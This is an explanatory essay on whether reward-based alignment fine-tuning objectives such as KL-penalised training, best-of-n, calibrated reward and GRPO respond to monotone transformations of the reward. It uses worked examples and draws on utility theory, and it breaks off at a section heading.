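# Should alignment training objectives be invariant to monotone transformations of reward?

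## How fine-tuning uses a reward, and what a monotone transformation changes

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first and longest, the model learns to predict text. The later stages, called fine-tuning, adjust it to answer people the way its developers intend. Alignment training is the part of fine-tuning that aims at good conduct, such as answering honestly or refusing when a refusal is right. In much of this training, some procedure gives each response a single numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

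Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and someone changes the rewards to 0, 1 and 100. This is a monotone transformation, meaning a strictly increasing function of the reward, so it keeps the responses in the same order. Should training with the new rewards produce the same model?

One argument for invariance is that if people only ever reported which response they liked better, rewards of 2 and 100 for the third response would record the same preference, so the choice between them should not matter. One argument against it is that the reward may be 100 because the third response keeps somebody out of hospital. *GOPO* (2026) describes a training method that uses only the order of the rewards within each prompt, while Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that training needs information about how much better one response is than another.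 In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note that every monotone transformation keeps the ranking, and ask whether some of them train better models than others.

### From comparisons to numbers

A prompt, *x*, is the text the model receives, and a response, *y*, is the text it returns. The model can give different responses to the same prompt, so we treat it as a policy, π, which gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before this stage of fine-tuning. The reward, r(x, y), is a single number for each pair of prompt and response.

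For some tasks, such as arithmetic, a program can check the answer and supply the reward. For most writing no such program exists, and asking people for scores works badly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an evaluator cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can reliably say which of two responses is better. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to turn them into numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of their reward difference:

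$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A reward difference of 0 means that people pick each response half the time, a difference of 1 means that they pick the better one 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. The sign of the difference shows which response people pick more often, and its size shows how often.

So the Bradley–Terry model distinguishes the two scorings. With rewards 0, 1 and 2, it predicts that 73% of choices go to the third response over the second; with 0, 1 and 100, it predicts that practically all of them do. Enough repeated comparisons would show which prediction is right, but a ranking of the three responses could not. Even repeated comparisons can't fully determine the rewards, as Wang and colleagues point out, because adding any amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves every difference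 between rewards for the same prompt, and so every prediction, unchanged.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information is the order of outcomes. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates it with a woman who lists foods on lined paper, better ones in higher rows and equally good ones in the same row. Any numbers that rise with the rows represent the list equally well.

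Cardinal information also includes how large the differences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff, with Bangkok three quarters of the way up. Utilities of 0, ¾ and 1 express this, and so do 1, 4 and 5, which come from multiplying by 4 and adding 1. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant is a positive affine transformation, which always keeps such ratios. Other monotone transformations can change them. In the opening example, the two steps are equal before the rescoring, and afterwards one is 99 times the other.

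*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls anything computed from a reward, such as a set of comparisons or an optimal policy, invariant to a transformation if transforming the reward leaves it unchanged. The definition applies to both the training data and the trained policy. When the data are invariant to a transformation, no amount of data will distinguish the original reward from the transformed one. This ambiguity doesn't matter for training if the policy is invariant to the same transformation. But if the data fit both the rewards 0, 1, 2 and the rewards 0, 1, 100, and the objective turns these into two different policies, then the choice between the policies rests on an assumption that didn't come from the data.

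### Two uses of one reward

The standard objective for fine-tuning on a reward is the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a charge for moving away from the reference policy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of new probability over old. The constant β sets the price. Training averages the whole expression over many prompts. If nothing restricts the policy, the maximum has a simple form:

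$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Best-of-n instead draws n responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The table shows the results of both procedures for the opening example, using a reference policy that gives each of the three responses probability one third, with β = 1 and n = 2.

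| Response | KL-penalised, rewards 0, 1, 2 | KL-penalised, rewards 0, 1, 100 | Best-of-2, either scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 9% | about 0% | 11% |
| Middle | 24% | about 0% | 33% |
| Best | 67% | about 100% | 56% |

Best-of-2 only ever asks which of two rewards is higher, so the rescoring cannot touch it. The KL-penalised policy changes a great deal.

Adjusting β can undo the effect of a positive affine transformation of the rewards. The added constant cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one, and multiplying both the rewards and β by the same number leaves the exponent unchanged. No β can undo the rescoring to 0, 1 and 100, because it is not affine. With β = 50, the best response is again e² times as likely as the worst, but the middle response is only 2% more likely than the worst, whereas originally it was 2.7 times as likely.

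*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) states that two rewards that rank all responses alike lead to the same optimal policies when the KL penalty has zero weight, because then only the top response counts. With a penalty, the optimal policies generally differ, and so do the full sets of policies that the two rewards yield as the weight varies. However, if the reference policy already gives better responses higher probability, both trained policies will too.

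Two more quantities depend only on how the reward orders responses. The calibrated reward of a response is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats, with ties counting as half. In the example, the calibrated rewards are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 under either scoring. The win rate of one policy over another is the probability that a response from the first is preferable to one from the second, and a policy's win rate over the reference policy is its average calibrated reward. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for best-of-n in terms of calibrated reward. If ties never occur, best-of-n from the reference policy multiplies each response's probability by n·C^(n−1), where C is the response's calibrated reward.

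In practice, training approaches its maximum in small steps. Each step samples some responses and gives each an advantage, a positive or negative weight that raises or lowers its probability. The designer can again choose whether the size of the reward affects these advantages. The rule in *GOPO*, for instance, ignores that size and would give the three responses advantages of −2, 0 and 2 whichever scoring is used.

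### Inside and outside the expectation

Whether a monotone function matters depends on whether it is applied before or after averaging. In an example with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one policy yields a reward of 2 or 4 with equal chance, and another yields 0 or 5 with equal chance, so their expected rewards are 3 and 2.5.

Applying a strictly increasing function h to each policy's expected reward never changes which policy is best. With expected rewards of 3 and 2.5, the first policy stays ahead because h(3) is greater than h(2.5).

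Applying the function to the rewards before averaging can change which policy ranks higher. If the function raises 5 to 10 and leaves the other rewards unchanged, the rewards keep their order (0, 2, 4, 10), but the policies' expected rewards become 3 and 5, so the second policy now has the higher one. Expected utility theory addresses why one should average such numbers at all, and which numbers to average.

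Some comparisons between policies hold whichever monotone function is applied to the rewards before averaging. One policy has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it is at least as likely to exceed each reward threshold and more likely to exceed at least one. No monotone transformation can then put the second policy ahead. Neither policy in the example dominates the other, because the first is more likely to exceed 1 and the second is more likely to exceed 4.5.

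With a KL penalty, the finished objective is the expected reward minus the penalty. Applying a monotone transformation to this whole objective does not change which policy is optimal. Transforming only the expected reward before subtracting the penalty changes the trade-off between the two. For a single prompt, this is equivalent to choosing a different penalty coefficient β.

Training averages reward over responses and then over prompts, so a function can be applied after the first average but before the second. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which make the expected reward on a question the probability of answering it correctly. They show that several popular training methods amount to maximising the average, over questions, of an increasing function h of that probability,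 with a different h for different methods. If there is only one question, maximising any of these functions is equivalent to maximising the probability itself.

The choice of h can matter when there are several questions. Suppose one policy answers each of two questions correctly half the time, and another answers one correctly 90% of the time and the other 20%. The second policy has the higher average, 55% against 50%. But the first has the higher average logarithm, because the logarithm drops steeply at low probabilities. Davis and Recht think the practical effect of h is hard to guess in such cases. They also point out that if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly with certainty, doing so is the best policy under every h, though h may still affect how training gets there.

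Their setting also shows why the opening example needed three responses. Two reward values have only one difference between them, so any monotone transformation of the reward is a positive affine one.

### One transformation for all prompts, or one for each

Suppose one prompt asks for the safe dose of a drug, with reward 0 for the wrong dose and 100 for the right one. Another asks for a birthday rhyme, with reward 1 for a dull rhyme and 3 for a charming one. A shared transformation applies one function f to all four rewards. It can change the gaps between them, but the right dose stays above the charming rhyme and the wrong dose stays below the dull one. A per-prompt transformation may use a different function for each prompt. It can send the doses to 0 and 1 and the rhymes to 0 and 1,000. This preserves the order within each prompt but not between prompts, since the charming rhyme now has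 a higher reward than the right dose.

Invariance to shared transformations is therefore the weaker property. A shared transformation preserves each response's rank among all responses to all prompts, while a per-prompt transformation can change it. An objective that uses these ranks is therefore invariant to shared transformations but still compares responses across prompts. An objective that is invariant to every per-prompt transformation makes no such comparisons. The calibrated reward has this stronger invariance. Balashankar and colleagues state its invariance for a single shared function, but their argument also works with a separate function for each prompt, because calibration compares a response only with other responses to the same prompt. If the reference policy gives both responses to each prompt equal probability, the calibrated rewards are ¼ and ¾ for the doses and the same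 for the rhymes.

Orderings of the answers within each prompt leave out the stakes, meaning how much a good answer to that prompt matters. Whitfill and Slocum observe that in a dataset of comparisons, a repaired safety flaw on one prompt and a more polished sentence on another each count as one win. The orderings within the two prompts do not determine how to trade one improvement for the other. Training may have to make that trade because all prompts share one network, so improving the answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another. Even where prompts do not compete, multiplying the rewards on one prompt by 100 lets the policy move much further from the reference policy on that prompt.

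The additive constant C(x) is a milder case of the same thing. It does not affect the KL-penalised policy because it cancels within each prompt. But Wang and colleagues warn that if a designer applies a nonlinear transformation to the raw reward before training, the result starts to depend on C(x), which the comparisons never determined.

An objective that allows each person a separate monotone transformation also discards intensity, which is how strongly a given person prefers one response to another. Cardinal information about each person separately would not restore it. Two travellers can have identical utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 even if one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option.

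### The order of the decisions

A designer first has to determine whether the order of outcomes is enough to choose between the available policies. If it isn't, the designer next has to check whether a candidate objective depends on reward magnitudes at all, and then whether the reward model's magnitudes are good enough to use. After that, the designer sets weights, first for prompts with different stakes and then for people who care to different degrees. It makes sense to choose a curve for the reward only after these steps. The hardest test of any curve is a rare catastrophic outcome, where a very large number is multiplied by a very small probability. The last decision is what attitude to risk training should give models that themselves choose between gambles.

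## Deciding whether an ordering is enough to choose between policies

A designer who could choose the response directly would need only an ordering, and would pick the top-ranked response. Economists reached the same conclusion about shoppers a century ago, after predecessors such as Francis Edgeworth had treated utility as a real quantity, "as real as his morning jam" in Paul Samuelson's words. Vilfredo Pareto pointed out in 1909, as van Praag recounts, that explaining what people buy takes only the contour lines of utility, each of which joins the bundles of goods a person likes equally. A shopper buys the bundle on the highest line they can afford, and it makes no difference how much higher that line is than the next.

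John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory on this basis. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* presents them as leaders of the ordinalist revolt of the early 1930s. According to Friedman's *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, Hicks showed that economists could use an ordering to do everything they were then doing with numbers. Lionel Robbins was more hostile to cardinal utility and held that nobody could measure it. Pareto's objection was instead that magnitudes are unnecessary. If he was right, we can drop them, but we may still need them if they are merely hard to measure.

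All of this concerns choices whose outcome the chooser knows. But choosing a policy means choosing a gamble over responses.

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. A good response explains the interaction correctly, an ok response sends the person to a pharmacist, and a bad response gets the interaction wrong. Policy A always gives the ok response. Policy B gives the good response 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time. If the utilities of bad, ok and good are 0, 1 and 2, B has the higher expected utility, 1.2 against 1. If they are 0, 1 and 1.5, A does, 1 against 0.9. The responses are ranked the same way in both cases, so the ranking alone isn't enough to decide which policy to train.

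### Getting the numbers from gambles

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from a person's preferences among gambles. Leonard Savage later extended their theory to cases where the probabilities aren't given. With that extension, it became the dominant economic model of individual decisions, as Moscati describes in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*.

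The theorem needs four axioms. Completeness means that, for any two policies, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R. Continuity means that some mixture of the good and bad responses is exactly as attractive as getting the ok response for certain. Independence means that someone who prefers P to Q also prefers a coin toss between P and a third policy R to a coin toss between Q and R, and the same goes for any other fixed probability. The usual argument for independence is that R is equally likely whether the person picks P or Q, so it should not affect that choice.

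Continuity also lets us measure utility with the standard gamble. We assign the worst response a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of the ok response is then the probability *p* at which getting the ok response for certain is exactly as attractive as a gamble that gives the best response with probability *p* and the worst otherwise.

Independence is the reason to average these numbers. Suppose we replace each of a policy's responses with the equally attractive gamble between the best and worst responses. No replacement changes how attractive the policy is, by independence. The policy then yields only the best or the worst response, and its overall chance of yielding the best is the average of the *p*s, which is its expected utility. Since a higher chance of the best response is better, the person must rank policies by expected utility.

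The same argument shows how much freedom is left in the scale. Suppose another set of utilities, *v*, also ranks every policy by its average. The ok response is as attractive as its gamble, so

$$v(\text{ok}) = p\,v(\text{best}) + (1-p)\,v(\text{worst}) = v(\text{worst}) + p\,\big(v(\text{best}) - v(\text{worst})\big)$$

This is *p* times a positive constant, plus a constant. So preferences over gambles fix utility up to a positive affine transformation, and other monotone transformations change some of the preferences.

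Policy B is a gamble between the best and worst responses, with a 60% chance of the best. A person should choose B if their *p* for the ok response is below 0.6, and A if it is above 0.6. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 give a *p* of one half, which favors B, while utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 give a *p* of two thirds, which favors A. The ordering is the same in both cases and implies only that *p* is between 0 and 1.

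Whitfill and Slocum apply these axioms to a developer's preferences over whole models. They prove that an algorithm that is told only which of two responses is better, however many comparisons it gets, cannot always find the most preferred model across all possible preferences and all sets of models that training could reach. The choice between A and B is a small example. Two developers, one with a *p* of one half and the other with a *p* of two thirds, would label every pair of responses identically but want different policies. The theorem covers comparisons without noise, so it leaves open whether the magnitudes that the Bradley–Terry model infers from noisy comparisons are the utilities one needs.

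### How a monotone transformation changes the attitude to risk

When outcomes are amounts of something, such as money, the shape of the utility function shows a person's attitude to risk. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured it by

$$\rho(x) = -\frac{u''(x)}{u'(x)}$$

which is positive when each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Pratt showed, as Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, recall, that for small gambles this number times half the variance is approximately the risk premium, the amount a person would give up on average in exchange for certainty.

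Suppose a gamble pays $81 or $121 with equal probability. Someone whose utility is the dollar amount values the gamble at its average, $101. Someone whose utility is the square root of the amount gets an expected utility of 10, the average of 9 and 11, and so values the gamble at $100. The $1 difference is the risk premium, which Pratt's approximation estimates at 99 cents.

The square root is a monotone transformation, and both people prefer more money to less. In general, replacing *u* by *h*(*u*) changes the measure to

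$$\rho_h(x) = \rho(x) - \frac{h''(u(x))}{h'(u(x))}\,u'(x)$$

A positive affine *h* has a second derivative of zero, so it doesn't change the person's aversion to risk. The person becomes more averse to risk if *h* bends downwards and less averse if it bends upwards. Changing the utilities from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 1.5 is a downward bend, which is why the choice moves from B to A.

Responses have no natural unit such as dollars, so in training, a measure of risk aversion describes one reward scale relative to another. Taking the square root of a positive reward before averaging makes training averse to risk in the original reward, even if nobody intended it.

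### When every increasing utility agrees

Dominance settles a choice between policies whatever the magnitudes, and nothing else does. To prove it, number the possible responses from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁ < *u*₂ < … < *u*ₘ. A policy's expected utility is then

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = u_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{m} (u_k - u_{k-1})\,\Pr(\text{response } k \text{ or better})$$

because a response collects every step of utility up to its own level. To compare two policies, multiply each step by the difference in their chances of reaching it, and add up.

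If the first policy has first-order stochastic dominance over the second, none of these differences is negative and at least one is positive. Every step is positive, so the first policy has the higher expected utility whatever the step sizes. Conversely, if the second policy is more likely to reach some level, it has the higher expected utility when the step up to that level is large enough and the other steps are small enough. So the first policy has the higher expected utility under every increasing utility function exactly when it dominates the second.

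A reaches at least ok 100% of the time and B only 60%, but B reaches good 60% of the time and A never does. Because the two distributions cross, the choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes. B has the higher expected utility whenever the step from ok to good is more than two thirds of the step from bad to ok. A developer who is sure that the harm from a wrong answer about medicines far exceeds the benefit lost by referring the user to a pharmacist can therefore choose A without assigning exact numbers.

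Magnitudes matter because training stops short of the policy that always gives the best response, which would dominate every other.

An ordering can still establish that training on a prompt has helped. Best-of-n and the KL-penalised optimum both multiply each response's reference probability by a factor that never falls as the reward rises. Responses above any reward threshold therefore get factors at least as large as those of responses below it, so their total probability cannot fall. If the reward ranks the responses correctly, both policies dominate the reference policy.

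Choosing between two trained policies is harder. Suppose the reference policy gives bad, ok and good responses equally often. After training, a cautious model gives them 10%, 45% and 45% of the time, and a bold model 20%, 20% and 60%. Both dominate the reference policy, but neither dominates the other. The bold model has the higher expected reward exactly when the reward gap between ok and good is more than two thirds of the gap between bad and ok, the same condition as for B.

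### Rules that use only the order

Averaging makes the choice of policy depend on the magnitudes of utilities, so a designer might look for a rule that doesn't average. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied two such rules. One is to maximise a quantile of utility, such as the median. The α-quantile is the lowest utility level such that the chance of ending up at or below it is at least α. Applying an increasing function to utility preserves the order of outcomes, so the quantile of the transformed utilities is the transformed quantile, and policies keep their ranking.

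B's median response is good and A's is ok, so B wins by the median. But at any quantile up to 0.4, B's response is bad, and A wins. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) treats the choice of quantile as an attitude to downside risk. At one extreme, a person judges each option by its worst possible outcome, and at the other by its best. The designer no longer has to decide how large the two steps are, but still has to pick a quantile, and the ordering of the responses doesn't determine which one.

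Manski's other rule is to maximise the chance of exceeding a critical level. A is the better choice if that level is "bad", and B is if it is "ok".

There are good reasons to want such rules. Rostek points out that quantiles are robust to extreme values and work for outcomes such as letter grades, where any numbers would be arbitrary. Someone who does have cardinal utilities may still want a choice that doesn't hinge on them. Manski and Mullahy, in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Health Policy?*, extend the idea from individual decisions to a planner's choice of health policy. And Rostek reports a result by Christopher Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only ordinal criterion that never ranks a dominated option strictly higher. (Chambers requires the score of an option to transform along with the utilities, which a quantile does and a probability of success does not.)

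The median rule has considerable drawbacks. A policy that gives the ok response 51% of the time and the bad one 49% has the same median as A, so the rule treats them as equal, although A dominates. Manski's remedy is to break ties with a second quantile, then a third, and so on. That doesn't help with B, whose median stays above A's even if the bad response could kill someone. Rostek advises against quantile maximisation where the spread of outcomes is a concern.

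Quantile rules also violate independence. Suppose a fault produces the bad response in one conversation out of five, whichever policy is running. A now gives 80% ok and 20% bad responses, with a median of ok. B gives 48% good and 52% bad, with a median of bad. The fault affects both policies equally, yet it switches the choice from B to A. Under expected utility, it would shrink the gap between the policies by a fifth without changing their order. In training, a block of prompts that both policies answer equally badly would act like the fault, so a developer judging models by their overall median could change which one ranks higher by adding prompts on which they don't differ.

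Another ordinal approach is to ask which policy's response is more likely to win a direct comparison. B beats A 60% of the time. With more than two policies, this can fail to produce a ranking. Number nine responses from 1, the worst, to 9, the best, and let three policies each choose evenly among three of them:

| Policy | Responses | Worst | Median | Best | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 2 | 4 | 9 | Y, with probability 5/9 |
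| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 1 | 6 | 8 | Z, with probability 5/9 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 | X, with probability 5/9 |

X beats Y in five of the nine possible pairings, because its 2 and 4 each beat Y's 1 and its 9 beats all three of Y's scores. Y beats Z and Z beats X in the same way. A developer who always replaced the current model with one that usually beats it could therefore cycle through the three policies forever. Each quantile rule produces a winner, but Z has the best worst case, Y the best median and X the best top response, so rules that use only the order can still recommend three different policies.

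Ranking policies by win rate against a fixed reference policy removes the cycles and satisfies all four axioms, because each win rate is an average of fixed numbers, the calibrated rewards. These numbers serve as utilities, and their magnitudes depend on how often the reference policy gives each response. If it gives bad, ok and good responses equally often, B has the higher win rate, 57% against 50%. If it gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, A has the higher win rate, 75% against 69%, even though a wrong answer is just as harmful as before. An objective can therefore be invariant to monotone transformations of the reward and still contain a judgement about how much better a good response is than an ok one.

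### Whether choices between gambles show how much people care

The standard gamble gives a number that predicts which gambles a person will take. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether it also measures the strength of the person's preferences.

Dyer and Sarin give the example of someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight or none. The gamble averages four, so by the Arrow–Pratt definition this person is risk averse. But they may value going from none to three exactly as much as going from three to eight, in which case the declining value of extra oranges explains their indifference without any aversion to risk itself. Dyer and Sarin therefore distinguish a value function, whose differences represent strength of preference between certain outcomes, from the utility function that predicts choices between gambles. They call a person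 relatively risk averse if utility is a concave function of value.

John Harsanyi thought the two functions should coincide, because preferences between gambles ought to depend only on how strongly a person feels about the outcomes. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* (1987), he stresses that von Neumann and Morgenstern set aside any pleasure or displeasure in the act of gambling, and argues that critics have often misread their utilities by overlooking this. With those feelings set aside, it's natural to think that only the value of the outcomes remains.

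Daniel Ellsberg, in 1954, and later Peter Fishburn rejected the identification of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with strength of preference. According to Dyer and Sarin, they objected that the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk, so they give no grounds for measuring it with lotteries. William Baumol concluded in 1958, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that the von Neumann–Morgenstern index is "just an ordinal measure" in the neoclassical sense. His conclusion is consistent with the fact that only affine changes to the utilities preserve every comparison of averages, because those averages only rank gambles.

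In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, Sarin gives conditions under which Harsanyi would be right that utility measures strength of preference. The key one is that how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another in one state of the world doesn't depend on the outcomes the two options share in other states. Dyer and Sarin note that neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms nor Savage's guarantee this. So Harsanyi's position needs an extra premise, which a person can reject without violating expected utility theory.

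More recent work mostly favours separating value from attitude to risk. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) imagine a second good that people can trade against money under certainty, and whose quantity never affects which money gambles they accept. The trades reveal the value of money without reference to risk. Utility must then be a function of that value with constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that its Arrow–Pratt measure is the same everywhere. Two expected-utility maximisers can value money identically and still accept different gambles. Dietrich's *Welfare vs. Utility* (2025) likewise describes utility as a hybrid of welfare and attitude to risk in welfare.

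The difficulty for this camp is measuring strength of preference. Dyer and Sarin concede that when people report it by introspection, no observed choice can verify their reports. Many economists distrust such data for that reason. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) credit Patrick Suppes with trying to treat utility as a measure of preference differences while still tying it to choices.

The practical danger for a designer is collecting one kind of number and using it as the other. Suppose a developer judges the step from bad to ok as important as the step from ok to good, but would give up a certain ok response only for a gamble between good and bad with at least a 70% chance of good. Ratings of importance would give utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and training on their average would favour B, although the developer prefers A. Harsanyi might have urged the developer to reconsider, while Ellsberg would have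 seen nothing to correct. If the aim is to choose the policy this developer prefers, the relevant number is the 70% from the standard gamble, because a policy is also a gamble over responses.

That reasoning is weaker once the model is in wide use. If a million people ask about the two medicines, B will give about 400,000 of them a wrong answer, and the developer can predict that total almost exactly. The developer then has to weigh the interests of the people who get good answers against those of the people who get bad ones, and an individual's attitude to risk may be a poor guide to that choice.

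## Testing whether an objective responds to magnitudes

A developer who would accept only gambles with at least a 70% chance of the good response can set the rewards to reflect that threshold. The threshold will influence the trained model only if the objective uses the size of the rewards. The kind of data a method trains on is a poor guide to whether its objective does so, because some methods train only on comparisons but still aim for a policy that depends heavily on how much better one response is than another.

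It is safer to test the objective by applying a strictly increasing function to a set of rewards, recomputing what the method would do, and comparing the result with the original. The test compares the two optimal policies if the method has a known optimum, or the advantages given to the same sampled responses if the method is easier to describe by its steps. Everything else has to stay fixed, including β and the reference policy.

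If even one monotone transformation of the rewards changes the result, the objective responds to magnitudes. A claim of invariance needs a proof, because finding a transformation that leaves the result unchanged doesn't rule out another that would change it. An engineer can test an objective without training anything, by cubing the rewards from one training batch and rerunning the few lines of code that compute advantages.

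Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, numbered from worst to best, and the reference policy gives each a quarter of the time. Their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 10. The test function lowers the fourth reward to 3 and leaves the others unchanged. The order stays the same, but the gap between the third and fourth rewards shrinks from 8 to 1, the same size as the other gaps.

### Methods with a known optimum

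Best-of-n only compares rewards, so it is invariant to any strictly increasing transformation of them. In the example, best-of-2 returns the fourth response 44% of the time and the third 31% of the time under either scoring.

With β = 1, the KL-penalised optimum, proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), gives the fourth response 99.95% of the time under the first scoring and 64% under the second. The third response's probability rises from 0.03% to 24%. This objective therefore responds strongly to magnitudes, because a reward gap of 8 multiplies the odds by nearly 3,000 and a gap of 1 by less than 3.

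The invariance of best-of-n doesn't carry over to training a model for use with best-of-n. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies an objective that maximises the average of the highest reward among k responses, minus a KL penalty. Its optimum is the same as that of ordinary KL-penalised training on the transformed reward

$$S(r) = k\int_{-\infty}^{r} F(u)^{k-1}\,du$$

where F(u) is the chance that a response from the optimal policy has a reward of at most u. The integral runs over the raw reward scale, so a wide gap adds more to S than a narrow one. With k = 2 and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the fourth response 84% of the time under the first scoring and 54% under the second.

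### The calibrated reward

A designer can make KL-penalised training ordinal by replacing the reward with the calibrated reward. As a formula, this is

$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) > r(x,z)\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) = r(x,z)\}\Big]$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The four responses have calibrated rewards of 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8.

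Balashankar and colleagues prove that applying any strictly increasing function *m* to the reward leaves these values unchanged. For any reference response z, m(r(x, y)) is greater than m(r(x, z)) exactly when r(x, y) is greater than r(x, z), and the transformed rewards are equal exactly when the original rewards are equal. Every indicator therefore keeps its value, and so does their average.

The transformation must be strictly increasing because ties change the calibrated rewards. For example, capping the rewards at 2 turns 0, 1, 2, 10 into 0, 1, 2, 2, which gives the top two responses the same calibrated reward of 3/4.

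Maximising the calibrated reward with a KL penalty and β = ¼ produces the four responses with probabilities 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%, whichever scoring the designer started from. The raw rewards 0, 1, 2, 3 produced the same probabilities with β = 1, because the calibrated rewards of four equally likely responses are ¼ apart, and dividing them by β = ¼ makes them 1 apart.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so in practice one draws K responses from the reference policy and counts how many the new response beats. Balashankar and colleagues bound the error of this estimate. With K = 100, there is a 95% probability that the estimates for all responses are within 0.14 of their true values. The estimate uses only comparisons, so it has the same invariance as the quantity it estimates.

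Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, arrived at nearly the same quantity for a computational reason. The probabilities in the KL-penalised optimum have to sum to one, which requires dividing by

$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Rare responses with high rewards dominate this average. If the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples.

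Matrenok and colleagues replace the reward with the share of reference responses that score no higher than the given response. If ties are rare, this quantile reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z is always β(e^(1/β) − 1) and doesn't have to be estimated. They present the method as a way to learn from absolute rewards, because it can train on single scored responses without pairing them. But "absolute" in this sense does not mean "cardinal", since applying any strictly increasing function to the original reward leaves the loss unchanged.

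Balashankar and colleagues show that, because of the uniform distribution, the optimal policy for a given β has the same KL divergence from the reference policy on every prompt when there are no ties, including the birthday rhyme and the drug dose.

### Advantages within a group: GRPO

Many current methods are easier to test one step at a time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one of the most widely used, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt it draws a group of G responses, scores them, and gives response i the advantage

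$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the group contains each of the four responses once.

| Response | Rewards, first scoring | GRPO advantage | Rewards, second scoring | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.34 |
| Second | 1 | −0.57 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Third | 2 | −0.32 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Fourth | 10 | 1.70 | 3 | 1.34 |

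GRPO discourages the third response under the first scoring and encourages it under the second, although its reward and rank are the same in both. A response's advantage is positive when its reward is above the group's mean, which falls from 3.25 to 1.5. With the other rewards fixed, GRPO encourages the third response whenever the fourth reward is below 5.

The advantages apply only to the current step. Under the second scoring, training at first raises the third response's probability, but as probability shifts to the fourth response, the typical group mean rises above 2 and training starts to lower the third response's probability. The KL-penalised optimum for these rewards gives the third response slightly less probability than the 25% it started with.

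GRPO's response to magnitudes is also limited, because an advantage cannot exceed √(G − 1), however far one reward is above the rest. For a group of four, the limit is 1.73. The fourth response is already close to that with a reward of 10, so raising its reward to 1,000 would change little. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, which raises the limit to 7.9 and leaves more room for a single outlier to dominate.

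*DeepSeekMath* presents sensitivity to reward values as a strength. It compares GRPO with a simpler method that reinforces every correct answer equally and ignores wrong ones. GRPO did better on two mathematics benchmarks, but it also lowers the probability of bad answers, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from using magnitudes.

### Positive affine changes, one prompt at a time

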